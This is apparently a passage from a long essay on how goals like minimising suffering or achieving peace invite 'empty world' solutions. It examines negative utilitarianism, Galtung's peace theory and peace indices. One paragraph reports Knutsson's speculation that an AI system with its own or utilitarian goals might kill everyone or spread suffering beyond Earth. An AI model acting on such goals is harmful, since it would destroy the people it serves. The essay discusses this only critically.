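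California and Wisconsin already did this in the early 1990s, using less detailed records. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that doctors there shifted bypasses towards healthier patients. They also found that heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states without New York's kind of report card. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because they doubted that such crude reports influenced doctors much.

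Risk adjustment is still necessary, since one hospital's heart attack patients may be sicker than another's, but it is harder because registries often hold good clinical data only on patients who had a procedure. Shahian and colleagues add that a heart attack is an unusually clear diagnosis with few possible treatments, so the method may not transfer easily to other illnesses. A hospital might also lower its death rate by diagnosing more mild heart attacks, much as admitting infants diluted the school's average. Many bypass patients have never had a heart attack. If a doctor decides not to refer someone with chest pain but no heart attack to a surgeon, that patient appears in neither the surgical nor the heart attack figures.

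## Minimising suffering

In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that governments should aim to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. Critics soon pointed out that a ruler with no other goal could prevent all future suffering by killing everyone painlessly, just as closing a school would end the fights there.

### Popper's proposal

In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise), Popper suggests replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He offers this as one of the fundamental principles of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". He also calls for tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, and for resistance to tyranny.

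His moral reason was that we are directly called on to help people who are suffering, while we are under no similar pressure to make a contented man happier. He also denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially when the pain is one person's and the pleasure another's. Where suffering can't be avoided, as in a famine, he wanted people to share it as equally as possible, so he was asking for more than a low total.

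He had political reasons too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he feared that rulers who pursue perfect happiness will impose their own idea of it on everyone else and accept one generation's misery for the sake of the next generation's bliss. Poverty, unemployment, war and disease are easier to identify, and people who disagree about the good life can agree to fight them. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes his view that governments should leave increasing happiness mainly to private initiative.

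### The ruler with the painless weapon

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, named the idea and raised the best-known objection to it. He imagines a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler doesn't use it, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die naturally. Using the weapon would therefore reduce suffering, so a ruler whose only duty is to minimise suffering must use it, an act Smart thinks we would rightly call wicked.

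The word "avoidable" in Popper's formula doesn't help, because the weapon makes all future human suffering avoidable.

Smart finds the same fault in smaller cases. On this view, a painless murder would benefit the victim by sparing them years of toothache and illness. The victim's family might grieve, but they would have to be glad if they accepted the view. If unregulated killing would cause chaos, the state could license it. Even a somewhat painful murder could be justified, since a stab in the back is brief compared with the pains of a lifetime.

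Smart anticipated that Popper would appeal to his other two principles, because a ruler who kills everyone is presumably intolerant and tyrannical. He replied that these principles are not basic in the way that minimising suffering is. He argued that we oppose even a benevolent tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but after the ruler used the weapon, no one would be left to suffer. He also argued that even if all three principles are basic, they conflict in this case, and anyone who takes the duty to minimise suffering seriously should let it override the others.

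The second reply assumes what it needs to prove. Someone with three basic principles can take all of them seriously and still put the ban on tyranny first when they conflict. The first reply is stronger against Popper, who wrote in the same note that all moral urgency is based on the urgency of suffering. If the case against tyranny rests only on the suffering that tyrants cause, it doesn't apply to a tyrant who leaves nobody to suffer.

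Popper answered that the conclusion would probably follow if minimising suffering were the test of a right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy, to be used with the other two. Smart's brother, J. J. C. Smart, agreed in *Negative utilitarianism* (1989) that no charitable reading makes Popper a negative utilitarian in the sense his brother had in mind. Popper's rule also assumes a government that serves a living population and can't lawfully reduce suffering by killing people.

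The objection therefore applies to a theory that Popper did not hold, though some philosophers have held something close to it. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius believed that no good can counterbalance certain evils. In 1955, three years before Smart, he raised the destruction of the world as an objection to his own view.

### Four worlds

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defines negative utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in less suffering. Under traditional utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a greater sum of happiness minus suffering.

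Suppose a ruler can leave things as they are, carry out reforms, kill everyone painlessly, or kill everyone painlessly and replace them with happier beings. The figures below are totals for everyone who lives from now on, including any suffering the choice itself causes. They measure suffering and happiness by how much each affects a person's well-being.

| World | Suffering | Happiness | Happiness minus suffering |
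|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Reformed | 40 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced | 40 | 5,000 | 4,960 |

Negative utilitarianism picks the empty world, and traditional utilitarianism picks the replaced one. Neither picks the reformed world, which most people would choose.

A compromise is to count both happiness and suffering but give suffering extra weight. With a weight of w, each world's score is its happiness minus w times its suffering. The reformed world then beats the empty world if w is below 25, and the replaced world does if w is below 125. The next table shows what each theory picks, with and without the option of replacing people.

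| Theory | All four worlds available | No replacement possible |
|---|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism | Empty | Empty |
| Suffering weighted 200 times | Empty | Empty |
| Suffering weighted 30 times | Replaced | Empty |
| Suffering weighted 10 times | Replaced | Reformed |
| Traditional utilitarianism | Replaced | Reformed |
| Any of these plus an absolute rule against killing | Reformed | Reformed |

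No choice of weight makes the reformed world the best of the four. The replaced world contains the same amount of suffering as the reformed world and five times as much happiness, so a theory based only on those two totals can't rank the reformed world higher. If the ruler had no way to empty the world permanently, pure negative utilitarianism would rank the reformed and replaced worlds equally, even if the ruler had killed everybody to bring about the replaced one.

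### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks negative utilitarianism fails even when nobody has to die. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), he distinguishes four versions of the view and objects to each.

Absolute negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. Ord imagines a utopia full of love and excitement and free of suffering. It is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. On the absolute view, someone who could prevent this would have no reason to, because neither outcome contains any suffering.

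Under lexical negative utilitarianism, happiness can break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, but it can never outweigh suffering, however slight. Suppose one inhabitant of the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose, and the pleasure of smelling the rose more than makes up for the pain. This view would still require everyone to live on muzak and potatoes if that would prevent the pinprick, even though the person spared it would lose as much as anyone else.

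According to a third version, happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but some suffering is too terrible for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Ord objects by imagining a thousand levels of pain between a pinprick and extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is at most twice as bad as the one below, agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as bad as a pinprick, which is still finite. A million people in agony are also only finitely worse than one. So if some amount of happiness can outweigh one pinprick, enough happiness can outweigh a million people in agony. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say either that at some point a barely noticeable increase in pain, or one extra pinprick, makes things infinitely worse, or that there is a limit to how much good happiness can do.

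The limit is less strange than the other two options. If each extra happy year were worth half as much as the one before, their total value would never reach twice the value of the first year, and there would be no sudden jump. The drawback is that the value of making one person happy would depend on how many happy people there already were, including those in distant places or past centuries.

The weak version gives suffering extra weight, as in the middle rows of the second table. Ord asks what common scale could measure happiness and suffering before the weight is applied. If the scale is moral importance, a unit of happiness matters as much as a unit of suffering by definition, and the theory becomes traditional utilitarianism. If the scale is how much each contributes to a person's well-being, the theory is coherent but faces what Ord considers the main objection to all four versions.

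People often accept some suffering for the sake of happiness. They run for a bus to get to the theatre, or stay hungry to see the end of a film. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness, a net gain of 5 each. A theory that gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness scores this exchange at 10 − 50 = −40 and forbids it. With a weight of 1.5, the theory permits this exchange but forbids accepting 8 units of suffering for 10 of happiness, which scores 10 − 12 = −2. In both cases, it forbids an exchange that would leave everyone better off.

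Ord's argument works well against a theory that simply adds up suffering. It doesn't refute Popper's narrower claim that one person's pleasure can't make up for another's pain, because everyone in the example suffers only for their own happiness. A theory could allow each person to decide whether to accept such a trade-off without allowing a crowd's enjoyment to outweigh the torture of one victim.

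A negative utilitarian can also deny that any experience is better than neutral. Knutsson reports that he has never had an experience he would call positive, and that he mainly felt relief after major accomplishments. If the theatre only relieves boredom or longing, then running for the bus means accepting a small suffering to avoid a larger one, which negative utilitarianism permits. Ord calls it crazy to think that happiness adds nothing to a person's well-being. Knutsson concedes that the disagreement comes down to fundamental judgements and that he isn't sure what more anyone can say. But most people think they have enjoyed things, and this counts against a theory that depends on denying that they have.

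Ord adds that anyone who thinks the average life contains more bad than good has to regard a murder as a great benefit to the victim, even if it upsets everyone else. They would also have to rate a health service more highly the fewer lives it saved, just as a misleading death rate rewarded surgeons for turning patients away.

He suspects that many people drawn to the theory actually care most about the worst off. He tests this by asking whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give some happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person, or even hesitates, is at least partly moved by concern for the worst off, and can act on that concern without holding that suffering matters more than happiness.

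### Killing everyone to make room for happier beings

Most critics who accuse negative utilitarianism of endorsing the end of the world prefer another theory that judges acts by their results, usually traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that their own theory has an equally alarming consequence. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described it in 1984 as the replacement argument, by which a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people, who would not otherwise have lived, take their place.

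The gain from replacement can be tiny. Suppose a paradise has no suffering and 1,000,000 units of happiness, and its replacement would have 1,000,001. Traditional utilitarianism requires the ruler to kill everyone in the paradise to gain one unit. Negative utilitarianism is similarly absurd, since it requires the ruler to kill everyone in a paradise whose only flaw is one pinprick.

Traditional utilitarianism sometimes requires killings that negative utilitarianism forbids. If the new beings would have 400 units of suffering and 6,000 of happiness, their world would total 5,600, more than any world in the table. A traditional utilitarian would then have to kill everyone and replace them with the new beings, even though this would quadruple the suffering in the present world. An empty world is also better under traditional utilitarianism whenever the future would otherwise contain more suffering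 than happiness. Knutsson thinks life on Earth as a whole is already terrible, and if he is right and the same is true of the future, the empty world is better under both theories.

Knutsson's comparison is weaker in the case Smart described, where the ruler has a weapon but no way to create happier beings. If the future holds more happiness than suffering, traditional utilitarianism implies that the ruler should leave the weapon alone, while negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler should use it. A critic can fairly say that traditional utilitarianism goes wrong only when the ruler also has the more exotic power to create happier beings. Knutsson answers that saying one theory goes wrong in "fewer" scenarios means little until someone explains how to count them. He is right about imaginary scenarios in general, but the two theories still differ in this one.

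He also argues that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing. People accept it when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder, whereas few would accept killing to make room for someone happier. But most of the ruler's victims would be neither suffering badly nor about to kill anyone, and many would be enjoying their lives, so these examples don't make it much easier to accept that the ruler should kill them.

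Defenders of traditional utilitarianism sometimes say that a good person would develop a firm disposition against killing, because people with such dispositions tend to produce better results. Knutsson points out that a negative utilitarian can say the same. But under either theory, killing would still be right whenever it had the best results, even if nobody with that disposition could bring themselves to do it.

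Knutsson's narrow conclusion therefore seems largely right. The prospect of killing everyone is a poor reason to switch between negative and traditional utilitarianism, because neither treats killing as wrong in itself. It is still a reason to reject both, though they fail in different ways. Negative utilitarianism prefers a world with nobody in it, which is the null solution, while traditional utilitarianism treats existing people as replaceable.

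### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

The version with a threshold looks more humane, because it would not end the world over a pinprick. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, defines it in terms of whole lives. There is some level of lifelong torment so bad that adding a single life at that level makes any population worse, however many wonderful lives are added along with it. In symbols, for any population X and any group Y of people whose lives are worth living,

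X ≻ X + Y + [tortured life],

where ≻ means "is better than".

Mogensen derives this from two claims that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives are added to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the overall result worse. This holds even if those lives are only slightly bad.

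The derivation first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than 1,000 slightly bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2,000 slightly bad ones, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first claim. By the second claim, any group of happy people can be outweighed by some number of slightly bad lives. Since one tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives together, it outweighs the happy people too.

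The proof also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no bearing on which option is better. Mogensen finds the first of these the easiest to give up, but doing so only weakens the conclusion from one tortured life to some larger number.

If Ord's chain of small steps is sound, enough pinpricks are worse than a million people in agony. The same reasoning applied to whole lives would overturn Mogensen's first claim, so anyone who rejects the threshold on Ord's grounds has to accept that a huge number of mildly disappointing lives could be worse than ten billion lives of torture. Mogensen doesn't say we should accept the threshold, but he thinks the alternatives are nearly as striking.

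Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" seems to support it. The happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a room, and some citizens leave when they learn this. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city is wronging the child by using it for everyone else's benefit. His reaction changes when he imagines that the child is in a distant country and suffers for unrelated reasons, but that the city would still lose its happiness if the child were rescued. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considered a similar story by William James and reports that his own reaction stays the same after this kind of change.

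The threshold doesn't rule out preferring the empty world. If even one person in the reformed world has a life below the threshold, the empty world is better, and some future people will almost certainly have terrible lives. If nobody falls below the threshold, happiness can outweigh the suffering that remains, and the replaced world is best.

Mogensen gives two reasons why the objection is weaker here. The first is that a defender could set the threshold so low that nobody can be confident any life will ever fall below it. This helps only if a small chance of the worst suffering can be ignored, which may not be possible if nothing can outweigh that suffering, much as an infinite penalty makes every risk unacceptable. The second and better reason is that the threshold view ranks populations but doesn't determine what anyone should do, so a person can hold that an empty world would be better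 and still have strong independent reasons to preserve humanity.

### Counting frustrated wishes

Painless killing causes no suffering, but it frustrates the victim's wish to go on living. Chao (2012), in *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, uses this to defend a negative theory. If the goal is to minimise frustrated preferences instead of pain, killing a hermit whom nobody knows is wrong even if the hermit feels nothing. Destroying the world would frustrate billions of people's wishes to live, go on holiday and see their friends.

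Suppose the first column of the table measured frustrated preferences, and killing everyone added 50 for the preferences it frustrated. The empty world would then score 50 and the replaced world 90, while the reformed world would still score 40. The reformed world would be best on this theory, even without a rule against killing.

The result reverses if humanity survives long enough. Killing everyone now frustrates the preferences of one generation, but letting people live adds more frustrated preferences with every later generation. If humanity lasted ten times as long, the reformed world might score 400, while the empty world would still score 50. Chao notes the related problem that a theory of this kind forbids people to have children, since no child's preferences will all be satisfied.

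Chao therefore proposes minimising the average frustration per person. People could then have a child whenever they expected it to have fewer frustrations than average. Killing the most frustrated people wouldn't normally improve the average, because it would frustrate what is probably their strongest wish, to stay alive. This depends on counting the frustrations of the dead. An average over only the survivors would improve whenever the most frustrated people died, just as expelling the worst fighter improved the school's average.

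The average version avoids the empty world, but it can still favour replacement. Suppose people have an average frustration of 20 over a normal life and 50 if someone kills them. Killing 100 people and replacing them with 10,000 others whose average is 5 would lower the overall average from 20 to about 5.4. Chao might exclude the newcomers, since he says the theory concerns only people who already exist or will necessarily exist. But his rule about children compares a new person's frustrations with the average.

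The theory is also a poor guide to whether to have children in a miserable world. If the average were 80, adding a child with an expected score of 79 would count as an improvement. Chao accepts that the theory will sometimes leave the most miserable person to suffer because the same resources would help others more, and he defends this as a form of triage.

### Adding a rule against killing

In an introduction to ethical views that prioritise reducing suffering, Knutsson and Vinding stress that many of these views don't aim only to minimise total suffering. Some combine a duty to minimise suffering with other duties and with rights that protect life and autonomy. Another, which Ragnar Ohlsson proposed in 1979, absolutely forbids benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable when that would mean someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering.

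An absolute rule against killing works like one of Nozick's constraints. It excludes the empty and replaced worlds because the ruler would have to kill to bring them about, and the reformed world is the better of the two that remain. The rule works equally well for a traditional utilitarian, which supports Knutsson's view that neither theory has a special defence against the objection.

However, the rule doesn't change how the theory ranks the worlds. If everyone freely decided not to have children, nobody would have killed anyone, but a negative utilitarian who accepted the rule would still have to welcome the resulting empty world, unless the last generation suffered more than all the later ones would have. A ban on coercion would rule out forced sterilisation but not a voluntary decision to stop having children.

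The philosopher Thomas Hurka imagines someone who can create either a world with billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or nothing. Negative utilitarianism implies that they should create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd, and a rule against killing doesn't help because there is nobody to kill. Knutsson and Vinding reply that nobody can create such worlds, and that real attempts to create happy populations would carry serious risks and use resources that could relieve extreme suffering. They also don't think anything is wrong with empty space or missing from it. The rule is enough if only the killing seemed wrong with Smart's ruler, but if the loss of everything good that would have happened also seemed wrong, the theory has to give happiness some weight.

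### Accepting the conclusion but not the violence

A negative utilitarian can also accept that Smart's ruler ought to use the weapon, but deny that anyone in the real world is in the ruler's position. Knutsson collects the practical reasons for denying this. People with unusual values achieve more by compromising with others than by threatening them, and people can often sense when someone would be willing to kill them. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, creatures that suffer could evolve again. No painless and certain weapon exists, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors in misery.

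Some of these considerations can also favour extinction. Humans might relieve the suffering of wild animals, but they might instead spread suffering to other planets, which extinction would prevent. Knutsson argues only that the balance of considerations is no clearer for negative utilitarianism than for traditional utilitarianism, whose followers have similar reasons to compromise and to fear that a plan to replace humanity would go wrong.

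Knutsson considers artificial intelligence because he thinks it might end humanity in a way that created many more sentient beings. A system with its own goals could expand beyond Earth and cause enormous suffering, so a negative utilitarian has strong reasons not to use AI to empty the world of sentient beings. A system with traditional utilitarian values might kill everyone and use the resources to create happier beings. Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach would probably be best under traditional utilitarianism too, because so much could go wrong.

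These reasons make it unlikely that a thoughtful negative utilitarian would attempt mass murder, which is a reply to critics who portray the theory's supporters as dangerous fanatics. But they don't meet Smart's objection, because he stipulated a painless weapon that works. They imply that his ruler should hold back only while the weapon is unreliable or suffering might return, whereas most people think the ruler should hold back because the victims have lives of their own.

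Other supporters hope to remove suffering and keep the people. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* argues that only a worldwide programme of bioengineering could end suffering throughout the living world, and notes that this would ironically require the kind of utopian planning Popper abhorred. If the programme worked perfectly, it would produce a world with no suffering and 1,000 units of happiness, which negative utilitarianism would rank equal to the empty world. If any chance of a single pinprick remained, the empty world would rank higher.

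## Peace as the absence of violence

An empty country has no wars, just as an empty world has no suffering. Peace research nevertheless began with a wish to end war's devastation, according to Kerman's *Kenneth Boulding and the Peace Research Movement*. Its researchers used surveys, statistics and game theory, and by the 1960s they were arguing about whether a society where nobody fights is necessarily at peace.

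### Galtung's two definitions

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung founded the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964. In its opening editorial, he distinguished negative peace, the absence of violence and war, from positive peace, which he described as the integration of human society. Two countries that ignore each other have negative peace, and they gain some positive peace if they start to trade, cooperate and settle their disputes in shared institutions.

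Galtung soon changed his mind about positive peace. In 1968, Herman Schmid, a researcher at Lund University, objected that peace researchers treated the parties to a conflict as equals, which favored the more powerful party. A master and a slave may cooperate closely, for example, but few people would call that peace. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (1969), Galtung accepted much of this criticism and redefined positive peace as the absence of structural violence, which he also called social justice.

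He now needed a definition of violence that covered more than killing and wounding. He proposed that violence is present when people are influenced in a way that keeps what they achieve, physically and mentally, below what they could achieve. Violence is direct when someone commits it, such as a man who beats his wife, and structural when there is no such person. If a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, or if the upper classes live twice as long as the lower classes, the harm comes from how the society distributes power and resources, even if nobody intends it.

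### The gap between potential and actual

What people could achieve depends on the knowledge and resources available. Galtung counts a death from tuberculosis as violence today, when medicine could prevent it, but not in the eighteenth century, when it may have been unavoidable. For mental achievements, where people disagree more about what is worth achieving, he relies on consensus. Low literacy can be a sign of violence because almost everyone values reading, but a low number of Christians can't, because there is no such agreement about the value of being Christian.

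Galtung suggests estimating potential lifespan from the average lifespan of people who benefit fully from existing knowledge and resources. If the best-served tenth of a population live to 80 on average and everyone else to 62, the population's average is 63.8, which is 16.2 years below the potential.

That estimate has a degenerate solution. If the best-served tenth lost their doctors and died at 65, the overall average would fall to 62.3 and the gap to 2.7 years, although nobody would live any longer. Under Galtung's definition, the gap would not shrink, because the knowledge and resources for a life of 80 years would still exist. But a government could close the gap by destroying that knowledge and those resources, and a scientist who discovers a cure widens the gap until every patient who needs it can get it.

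Positive peace is therefore also the absence of something, despite its name. An uninhabited island has no unequal life chances, so by the 1969 definition it has positive peace as well as negative peace. The 1964 definition did not have this flaw because it required integration, which is impossible without people.

Galtung also proposed adding up the years of life lost to direct and structural violence, which at least counts the people killed in emptying the island. Suppose 1,000 islanders could live to 80 but injustice cuts their lives to 60, a loss of 20,000 years per generation. Killing them all at an average age of 30 would lose 50,000 years. The massacre is far worse for that generation, but it leaves no later generations to lose any years. By the third generation, the unjust society has lost 60,000 years, more than the massacre. Chao's theory of frustrated preferences has the same problem.

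### Peace by conquest

The Roman historian Tacitus gave the best-known description of peace achieved by emptying a land of its people in the *Agricola*, which he wrote in about AD 98 about his father-in-law's campaigns in Britain. Before a battle in what is now Scotland, a Caledonian leader named Calgacus tells his men that the Romans "make a desert and call it peace". Tacitus probably invented the speech, but his account of the aftermath supports the accusation. He reports 10,000 Britons dead and describes silence everywhere the next day, with the hills deserted and houses smoking in the distance.

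A conqueror can also disarm the other side. In 149 BC, Rome ordered Carthage, which it had already defeated in two wars, to give up its weapons. According to the historian Appian, the Carthaginians handed over armour for 200,000 men and 2,000 catapults. The Romans then told them to abandon their city and move inland. They refused, made new weapons and held out for three years. Rome finally ended its wars with Carthage by destroying the city and selling some 50,000 survivors into slavery.

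Disarming one side doesn't always lead to its destruction. The Allies disarmed Germany and Japan in 1945, and both countries later governed themselves and prospered without returning to war. But if we only count later wars, their peace looks the same as that of Carthage, which Rome disarmed and then destroyed.

Galtung's definition of direct violence includes more than battles and deaths. It also includes prison, detention and exile, which restrict people's movements, and threats, even if nobody carries them out. By this definition, a province that stays quiet because a garrison stands ready to kill rebels doesn't have even negative peace, although it would appear to if an observer counted only battles or deaths.

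### Quiet through segregation

Segregation is harder to detect because it can keep people quiet with very little direct violence. Galtung grants that structural violence can abolish direct violence between groups for a time. When people at the bottom can deal with each other only through those at the top, they have little chance to organise a vote, a strike or a revolt. They are too isolated and overawed to attack, and those at the top have nothing to fear. He adds that this arrangement does not stop fighting within each group and can break down in great outbursts of violence.

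For this reason, he warns that researchers who study only direct violence can easily end up accepting "law and order" societies. He compares the violence in such a society to the work stored in a compressed mattress spring, which shows only when the mattress falls apart.

Martin Luther King described a case of this in 1956. Autherine Lucy, the first Black student to attend the University of Alabama, had been in classes for only a few days when a mob rioted against her. The trustees suspended her, citing her safety, and later expelled her. In his sermon "When Peace Becomes Obnoxious", King recalled a newspaper report that things were quiet in Tuscaloosa and there was peace on the campus. The report was accurate, but the university had achieved this peace by removing the person the mob wanted to attack.

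King returned to the point in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), a reply to white clergymen who had called his demonstrations untimely. He complained of white moderates who preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to "a positive peace which is the presence of justice". Unlike Lucy, who was gone from the campus, Birmingham's Black residents were still there, but the city silenced them by keeping most of them from voting and jailing those who marched. In King's view, the marchers had brought existing tension into the open rather than created it.

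King's positive peace is closer to Galtung's later definition of peace than to his first, but King defined it as the presence of justice among people, which an empty city can't have.

### Boulding's objections

Kenneth Boulding, an English-born economist who helped establish peace research in the United States, thought Galtung had stretched the word "violence" too far. In "Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung" (1977), he called structural violence a metaphor that likens poverty to a thug beating and robbing someone. The metaphor suggests that someone is to blame for poverty and that getting rid of them would end it. Boulding thought this was mostly untrue of the modern world. Poverty and violence sometimes affect each other, but the processes that keep people poor are mostly unlike those that lead them to fight.

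In *Perspectives on Violence*, Boulding defines violence in its broadest sense as the deliberate creation of "bads", things that make people worse off, and names malevolence and threats as its main sources. This definition requires an agent, so it includes a famine caused by a siege but not one that nobody intended. Galtung counts either famine as violence if it was avoidable.

Boulding also objected to the priorities that the new vocabulary encouraged. Calling the prevention of war "negative" peace made it sound second-rate at a time when a nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people. He preferred to aim for "stable peace", in which war is so unlikely that neither side takes it into account, as between the United States and Canada. Stable peace is an absence of war, but destroying one side can't achieve it, because it requires two sides that could fight and have no thought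 of doing so.

Galtung had already answered some of this in his 1969 paper. He declined to rank direct and structural violence, comparing the choice to whether medical research should focus on cancer or heart disease. He also addressed nuclear war. He wanted researchers in Europe to concentrate on direct violence because tensions there might lead to a nuclear war, and researchers in the Americas to concentrate on structural violence, which he believed was already killing people there on a nuclear scale every year.

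Galtung largely agreed with Boulding about blame. He avoided the word "exploitation" partly because it leads to unfounded accusations that someone intends the harm, and he insisted that removing the people at the top of a violent structure doesn't remove the structure. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady later raised the related worry that a single word suggests a single problem with a single cure. *Structural Violence* argues that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each criticism in Coady's *Morality and Political Violence* (2008). The 1969 paper supports this defence at least on this point, since Galtung argues at length that direct and structural violence can occur independently and work by different mechanisms.

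Galtung's reason for using the word "violence" at all is less convincing. He says that if violence meant only deliberate bodily harm, highly unacceptable societies could count as peaceful. But people can call a society peaceful and still condemn it as unjust. He considered replacing the word "peace" with the names of the two goals, absence of violence and social justice, but kept it because so many people value it. That is a good reason for a campaigner, but it doesn't show that poverty and assault are the same sort of thing.

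### Force in the name of justice

If injustice is a form of violence, then an armed revolt against it can look like self-defence. Suppose unequal medical care kills 3,000 people a year, and a revolution could end the inequality but would kill 10,000. After four years, the revolution would have prevented 12,000 deaths, more than it caused. The reasoning is the same as in Nozick's utilitarianism of rights.

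Galtung wanted peace researchers to make such calculations. His impression was that the Cuban revolution had reduced structural violence by more than the direct violence it caused, though he said the claim needed evidence and should take account of structural violence under Castro. But he refused to base political action on the calculations. If the only rule were to reduce violence, any reduction would be acceptable, however small, and people might overlook the tendency of some violence to breed more. These are reasons to seek a larger reduction and to look further ahead, but they would not rule out killing the 10,000 if the forecast were good enough.

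He has better arguments against relying on force. Revolutionaries can incapacitate the people at the top, but others may take their places and leave the structure as it was. Violence also tends to spread, both to the opponent and within the revolutionaries' own ranks. He disputes that only force can end injustice, since some structures seem to have changed without it. Even if force had always been necessary so far, he adds, that would be a reason to look for conditions that would make it unnecessary. He places most hope in nonviolent action, which can help a weaker group separate itself from a stronger one or bring the two together once they can meet as equals.

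Galtung concedes that people who refuse to use force may be left with nothing to do in a highly repressive society, and that doing nothing can amount to supporting the injustice. He gives no rule for such a case, but says that both goals matter and that we should be slow to condemn anyone who achieves only one. King's rule was to treat nonviolence as a constraint on his own movement and pursue justice within it. This excludes the revolution in the example, whatever the totals are.

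### Measuring positive peace

The Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank based in Sydney, ranks 163 countries separately on negative and positive peace. Its Global Peace Index measures the absence of violence or the fear of violence. Its Positive Peace Index measures the attitudes, institutions and structures that the institute says create and sustain peaceful societies. A lower score is better on both indexes.

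The positive index has eight parts, or "pillars":

- well-functioning government
- sound business environment
- equitable distribution of resources
- acceptance of the rights of others
- good relations with neighbours
- free flow of information
- high levels of human capital
- low levels of corruption

Each pillar has three indicators, for 24 in all. The indicators for free flow of information are press freedom, the quality of information, and telecommunications infrastructure.

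The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Positive Peace Report 2024* (2024) explains how the institute chose its pillars of positive peace. The institute examined more than 24,700 datasets, together with current thinking about the causes of conflict, and derived the pillars from the data that correlated most strongly with a country's internal peacefulness on the Global Peace Index. A search this wide will find some correlations by chance. If none of the data had anything to do with peace, about 1,235 datasets would still pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Choosing the strongest correlations reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

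The method also makes positive peace depend on negative peace. Vision of Humanity's *Introducing the Concept of Peace*, on the institute's website, presents the index as continuing Galtung's legacy. But Galtung insisted that social justice was a goal in its own right, whereas the index includes a measure of justice only if it is associated with low violence. If segregation reliably kept violence low, the institute's method would give no reason to count it against a country.

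#### The 2026 edition

The *Positive Peace Report 2026* (2026) found that positive peace improved by 1.7 per cent worldwide between 2015 and 2024, with 112 countries improving. Telecommunications infrastructure improved by 36.8 per cent over the same period. Without that indicator, the index would have fallen by 0.1 per cent, and more countries would have declined than improved.

The effect was especially odd for free flow of information. Vision of Humanity's *What is Positive Peace Index?* reports that this pillar improved by 8.4 per cent, more than any other, although press freedom and the quality of information both declined. Better phone networks help information to flow, but they don't make up for closed newspapers. The institute helpfully points out this problem, which is easy to miss in the headline figure.

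#### Whether repression can earn a good score

Repressive countries can do fairly well on the index of negative peace. The *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) ranks Laos 58th, Turkmenistan 66th and the United Arab Emirates 73rd, all in the better half of the table. The institute's full report ranks the United States 134th and marks Nepal down after the 2025 protests, in which young people brought down the government. Marking Nepal down is justified because people died in those protests, but a country where nobody dares to protest avoids that penalty. Repression doesn't guarantee a good rank, though. North Korea is 147th, partly because the index also counts militarisation and state terror.

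Repression directly lowers a country's score on the positive index, which includes indicators such as press freedom, the rule of law and government openness. Rahmati (2026) reports in *Positive Peace Index* that Afghanistan ranks near the bottom after media freedom fell by almost 79 per cent. The null solution wouldn't work either, because an empty country would have no schools, businesses or working government to measure.

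A competent autocracy could still get a good score, because gains on some indicators can offset losses on others. Suppose all 24 indicators counted equally, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and a government worsened press freedom by 3 points and the quality of information by 2. Its overall score would worsen by 5 ÷ 24, or about 0.21. Improving five other indicators, such as health or the ease of doing business, by 1 point each would cancel the loss. Uzbekistan, an authoritarian state, was among the countries that improved most in both the 2022 and 2024 editions. Some of that improvement probably reflects real reforms after its long-time ruler died in 2016, but we can't tell how much from the overall score.

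A government could also improve its country's figures by expelling its poorest minority. Average health and schooling would rise, and the expelled group's grievances might no longer be counted.

The institute looks for quiet that may not last by comparing the two indices. A country has a "positive peace deficit" if it is less violent than would be expected from its institutions. This comes close to measuring the tension in Galtung's mattress spring. The institute reports that 90 per cent of the countries its model expected to become substantially less peaceful did so. That suggests its warnings are usually right, but the figure leaves out collapses that came without a warning. A quiet country with a repressive government may have no deficit if the government also builds good schools and phone networks.

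## Animal welfare as freedom from suffering

A farmer decides which hens are born and when they die, which a government seldom does for its people. The farmer can therefore always reduce the number of suffering hens by killing them or breeding fewer. Yet the Five Freedoms, the best-known statement of what people owe to farm animals, mostly list things that animals should be free from.

### From five movements to five freedoms

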